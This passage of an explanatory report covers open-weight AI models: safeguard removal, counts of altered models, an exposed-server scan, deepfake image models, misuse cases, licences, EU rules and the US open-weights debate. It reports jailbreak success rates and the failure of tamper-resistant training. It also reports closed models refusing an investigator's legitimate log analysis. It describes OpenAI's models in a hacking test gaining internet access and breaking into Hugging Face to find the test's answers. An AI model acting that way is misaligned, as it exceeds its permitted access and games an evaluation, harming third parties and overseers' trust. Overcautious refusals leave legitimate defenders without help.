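| Experiment | Attacker's data | Attacker's computing | Attacker's skill | Within a hobbyist's means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's worst-case test | Specialist sets, some needing expert knowledge to build | Perhaps $1 million or more | That of an AI laboratory | No |
| Data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | Scientific text, 305 million tokens of training | 34 GPU-hours | Ordinary fine-tuning | Computing and skill yes, data less easily |
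| Tamper-resistant training in later tests | Examples of the harmful task | A few hours or less for a small model | Ordinary fine-tuning, sometimes less | Yes |

A worst-case test that assumes a powerful attacker can be reassuring about weaker ones. If a million dollars and OpenAI's software could not make gpt-oss dangerous in August 2025, a hobbyist with one graphics card was very unlikely to manage it. For a protection, the attacker's resources show how much it has withstood, and a low figure suggests that it is weak. Tamper-resistant training has mostly failed against attacks that took no more effort than running a LoRA tutorial.

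Filtering holds up better against hobbyists because teaching a model a missing science takes a large and accurate collection of specialist text, which they usually lack. Most home projects train on only hundreds or thousands of examples. Someone who doesn't know the subject will also have trouble telling whether the model has learned it correctly. Memory is not the obstacle, since half of the *Deep Ignorance* attacks used LoRA, which reduces the memory needed for training.

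Size also gives the largest models some protection. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because fine-tuning and running such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They also acknowledge that a single such attacker can weaken this protection by modifying a model and publishing the result. Others then need only enough hardware to run it, and quantization reduces that requirement.

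## Reports of use and misuse, and the responses of hosts and governments

Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are free to download, and nobody knows how many people use them or for what. The field evidence is upload counts, an internet scan, a decoy, a few criminal cases and people's own accounts. The clearest evidence of harm is for sexual images of real people. For language models, the evidence of both harm and benefit is thinner and rests mostly on single cases.

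### How many altered models there are

In 2024 Hugging Face listed about 600 models whose safeguards someone had removed using one common technique. By May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. The whole site roughly doubled in size between early 2025 and early 2026, so altered models grew in number much faster than the rest. They were still only about one in 400 of the site's models.

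Later counts used different definitions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models in July with any of three labels that advertise missing safeguards. Later in the year, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 results for a single search term. The number is clearly rising, but these counts can't be compared to give a growth rate.

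Counts of altered models don't measure use. One altered model can appear many times, because other people upload quantized copies in several sizes. Peter Garraghan, who founded the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version. If so, the number of altered models partly reflects how many models companies release and how many volunteers repackage them. Download figures don't show how many people use a model, or whether those people are novelists, security testers or fraudsters.

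The labels are the uploaders' own claims, and some of the models still refuse some requests. But the counts leave out models that people alter and never share. Some people who want a model without safeguards don't need an altered one. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of the unaltered GLM-5.3 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai.

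### A scan of exposed servers

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a 293-day search for publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, carried out the search with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can open it to the internet, on purpose or by mistake. The researchers found 175,108 servers open in this way, in 130 countries.

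Most of the servers appeared only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while the most persistent 13%, about 23,000 machines, accounted for 76% of all sightings. Home internet addresses change, so if the researchers identified servers by address, they may have counted some home computers several times.

Nearly half of the servers had a model in Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that lost little in Kurt's benchmark tests and Kadadekar's safety tests. The most common size was 8B to 14B. So people who run their own models seem to choose much the same files that hobbyists recommend.

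At least 201 servers, or about one in 870, ran a model with standing instructions to ignore its safeguards. This is a minimum because the researchers could read only the instructions that a server exposed. The count would also miss models with altered weights, which need no such instructions.

The researchers warn that outsiders could use these servers to write spam at the owner's expense. Almost half of the servers also advertised tool calling, which might let an intruder reach private files or other software through the model. SentinelLABS infers these dangers from how the servers were set up and reports no case of exploitation. The scan is good evidence of careless security but is of little use for studying criminals who run their own models, since they have good reason to keep their machines off the public internet.

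### Image models that depict real people

The evidence is stronger for image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied adapters and other derivatives that make an image generator produce pictures of a particular person. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with about 14.9 million total downloads by the end of 2024. Four-fifths were tagged as LoRA adapters. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

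A small group of people uploaded many of these models. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one, while a single user had shared 975. The 100 most popular models accounted for almost a tenth of the downloads, and 97 of them depicted individual women.

The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 derivatives of two popular families of image models, using their names and descriptions. They found about 2,080 that depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. None of the model pages they examined mentioned the person's consent.

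The researchers made no images and could not count the images other people made. Download figures could overstate or understate that number, since many downloaders may make nothing and one may make thousands of images. Many of the descriptions hinted at sexual use, which is evidence of what the tools' makers intended but not of what users did. The study does directly document the publication of tools for imitating named women without their consent, which is arguably wrong in itself.

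In a later experiment that came closer to observing use, the European non-profit AI Forensics set up a decoy image-editing tool on Hugging Face in 2026, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The tool recorded requests but produced no pictures. Nothing in its labels suggested adult use, yet 73% of the 1,081 submissions it received in a week were sexual. Of those sexual requests, 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor. Almost all the people in the uploaded pictures were women.

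These were only attempts, since the decoy produced no new images. But the people making them expected a result, and when AI Forensics tested nine popular tools with a picture of an invented woman, seven complied. A week of submissions to one tool can't establish a rate for the whole site, and one person may have sent many of them. The submissions do show that such requests are not rare.

### Criminal cases and claims of misuse

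Criminal cases can connect a model to a particular act because investigators can search the suspect's computer. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to produce sexual images of children, and with sending some to a minor. The charges are allegations, but court filings describe images found on his laptop, which is evidence that a study of uploads could not provide.

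Cases involving open-weight language models are harder to find. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that government officials had been sent malicious software that used a Qwen coding model to generate commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The software accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service, where the company could in principle detect and block the requests, and the attackers did not run the model privately. There is no sign that they had altered it.

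That summer, the security company ESET also announced that it had found ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and many news reports treated it as the first of its kind. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was a prototype they had built for a study. The software worked, so the danger was real, but it had no victims.

Other reports depend on what people say about themselves. WXXI News described a member of an extremist chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a cybercrime forum where one user sought help with scam calls and another recommended a program for removing safeguards. These accounts show interest in misuse, but they don't show that an attack or a fraud took place, or that a model gave these people anything they could not have found elsewhere.

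The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare, and it isn't evidence that misuse is common. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using its closed models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned their accounts. If the same people had used an open model at home, there would probably have been no report.

Altered models can also harm the people who download them. GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* describes a researcher's scan of more than 3 million repositories, which found five "uncensored" models containing malware. One uploader published two harmless-looking models in mid-November 2026, then activated the hidden malware with an update later that month. It could steal saved passwords and record what the user typed. The report doesn't give the number of people infected.

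### Defensive and private uses

The best-documented benefit comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of the company's servers, stole credentials and carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how staff worked out what had happened. Their log of more than 17,000 events was far too long to read quickly, so they wanted language models to reconstruct the sequence. They first tried leading closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

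The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that it says would normally take days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left its systems.

OpenAI later disclosed that the intruder was one of its own systems. During a test of hacking ability, its models had gained internet access and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun the analysis with open models before the two companies made contact.

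The incident shows that an open model can be useful when closed ones are unavailable. It provides less evidence about removing safeguards, because Hugging Face names the ordinary release of GLM-5.2 and mentions no altered version. The company also states that it "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed providers can instead give trusted defenders more access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face within days, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. In the same article, the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik says that limits on legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage while attackers have capable models, and the analyst Shrenik Kothari favours controlled access over removing the limits.

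A reader of the disclosure asked whether a 27B model would be good enough for such an analysis, and another replied that four NVIDIA Spark desktop computers can run GLM-5.2. This is plausible, because the four computers have 512 GB of memory in total (128 GB each), and a model of GLM-5's size takes about 420 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. A small company could afford this hardware, though most hobbyists could not.

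Privacy is the other main reason to run a model on one's own machines. The therapist on r/LocalLLaMA is one example, but a forum post can't show whether the model worked well. Isabella Wiest and colleagues tested a similar use in *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval* (2024). They used Llama 2 models, which a hospital can run without sending records to an outside company, to extract signs of liver disease from 500 patient histories. The 70B version found every case of cirrhosis that doctors had identified, and correctly ruled it out in 96% of the other patients. It was less reliable on vaguer symptoms, and missed about a quarter of the cases of confusion.

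The study used records from a research database, so it measured accuracy and not whether any patient received better care. The benefit to patients is inferred, as the harm is in the server scan. The evidence for offline use is similar. The Ukrainian question-answering system worked without a connection in a competition, but there are no reports of everyday use.

Claims about altered models call for the same caution. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that altered models can help catch criminals and support security research. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing safeguards, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He may be right, but nobody has published the survey of users needed to check.

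### Licences and the rules of hosting sites

A developer that has released a model's weights still has some influence over their use through the licence, which may forbid particular uses. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) looked at ten leading developers of open and closed models. All ten published such rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. Enforcement is especially difficult for downloaded weights, because the developer has to learn about the breach and identify the person responsible before it can make a legal claim. Misuse usually doesn't breach a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

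Hosting sites have more practical power because they can delete files and close accounts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the site's rules, quotes a requirement that uploaders take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that a model could produce child abuse or pro-terror material. The rules also forbid content designed to damage computers or gain unauthorised access to them.

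Hugging Face has applied these rules unevenly. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's investigation. One was another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

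The wording of the rules may explain the difference. A model advertised for attacks is plainly designed for them, while a general model that seldom refuses can do many things, including attacks. If the site judges models by their stated purpose, an uploader can avoid removal by writing a blander description. Judging them by what they can do would require the site to remove many capable models that nobody has altered.

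Hawkins and colleagues found signs that firm rules affect which models a site hosts. In their hand-labelled sample, models depicting real people made up almost 4% of the derivatives on Hugging Face, which required consent for such depictions, and about 18% on Civitai, which then had no clear ban. The two sites attract different users, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Civitai did enforce its ban on realistic depictions of minors. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images, and the researchers found no model designed to depict minors realistically.

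Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. After Civitai banned depictions of real people in May 2025, volunteers copied many of the deleted models to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced them there. Hugging Face removed some of them after this and other reports, but in 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found more than a dozen models by a single user that targeted people in and around politics. Most of the accounts that Transformer had identified in an earlier investigation were still open.

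### The law, and who counts as a provider

Most existing law deals with what people do with a model. Transformer notes that sharing sexual images of someone without consent is illegal in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and that making them is illegal in the UK and some US states. Neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools made to create such images, although the UK had passed one that it had not yet implemented. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, sites that host users' content must act on notices about illegal material.

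The EU's AI Act also puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. This raises the question of when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission answered it in its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. A modifier becomes a provider if the change is significant, and the suggested test is the amount of computing:

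computing used for the modification > one-third of the computing used to train the original

A typical home project falls far below this. Training a model from scratch takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, while training a LoRA adapter takes about four. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. A hobbyist who trained an adapter for it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, would use 30 million tokens.

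| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third of that | | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Home LoRA run | 4 × 8 billion × 30 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The hobbyist's training run at home uses 1/250,000 of the computing that would make the hobbyist a provider. The hobbyist would have to train an adapter on 7.5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. If the original developer hasn't disclosed its computing and the modifier can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for ordinary models at a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 35,000 times what the hobbyist's run uses. Rounding a model's weights involves no training.

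Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. The rule therefore spares hobbyists a burden meant for large companies, but it is based on how much computing a change takes rather than on what the change does. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result stays far below the threshold, because the removal takes very little computing, while a company that spends months improving a model's Finnish could exceed it.

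The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission called the one-third figure indicative, acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach it, and left room to change it. Under the Act's timetable, providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. Someone whose modification falls below the threshold still has to obey the criminal law and any other rules on how they use the model.

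### The American dispute over open weights

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models, but the Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models that same year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). In April 2026 members of Congress watched a demonstration of models with their safeguards removed, and one member, Andy Ogles, called it frightening.

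The question became urgent in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes measures the administration had weighed, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation. None of these measures was law. Meanwhile CAISI, the government's testing centre, kept assessing Chinese models. Fasano and colleagues note that it published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September.

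On 24 July a group of companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta published a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. It had 77 signatories within three days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 by 3 August. In the text, given in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that a ban is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find and fix faults in models they can inspect. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

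Anthropic did not sign. In a post published by the company on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it had never advocated a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among them. He wants limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

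The two sides therefore disagree about who gains more from a capable model that anyone can have. The signatories expect defenders to gain at least as much as attackers. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more. He gives the example of biology, where an attacker might work quickly with common materials while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. The Hugging Face investigation supports the signatories' view in computer security, where a defender can use a model to read a log or repair a program the same day, but it is little evidence about biology. Both sides also have money at stake, since many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

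Some security specialists hold views from both camps. CrowdStrike signed the letter, but in November its chief executive, George Kurtz, warned that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails" and told Stokel-Walker that altered models were "certainly problematic". The security expert Alan Woodward sees a clear risk in giving such models away, but accepts that they help professionals investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants a middle course in which people could customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

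Others think the attention to open weights is misplaced. The programmer antirez replied to Amodei that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks, and that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory while it tests a new model. The July intrusion fits that prediction, since it began with OpenAI's own test. Weidmann objects on political grounds, arguing that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good.

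Lee and colleagues studied members of r/LocalLLaMA, who doubted that restrictions could work. Some thought companies released weights partly to make later laws unenforceable. Others feared that if trusted sites stopped hosting models, people would get them from a black market, where the risk of tampering would be greater. The malicious models found in November make that fear reasonable, although those were already on Hugging Face.

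Bad actors will exist whatever anyone publishes, but restrictions might reduce the number of people who act on an impulse. AI Forensics' decoy drew hundreds of sexual requests in a week without advertising, probably because it was free and took seconds to use. Making such tools harder to find could deter many of those users, but it would do much less against a state hacking group, which could keep its own copy of any released model.

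Mandatory testing has a similar gap because it would apply to the developer before release. It could keep a dangerous model from being published but could not govern what people do with a model that passed. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global to be effective, and that China's government would have to take part.
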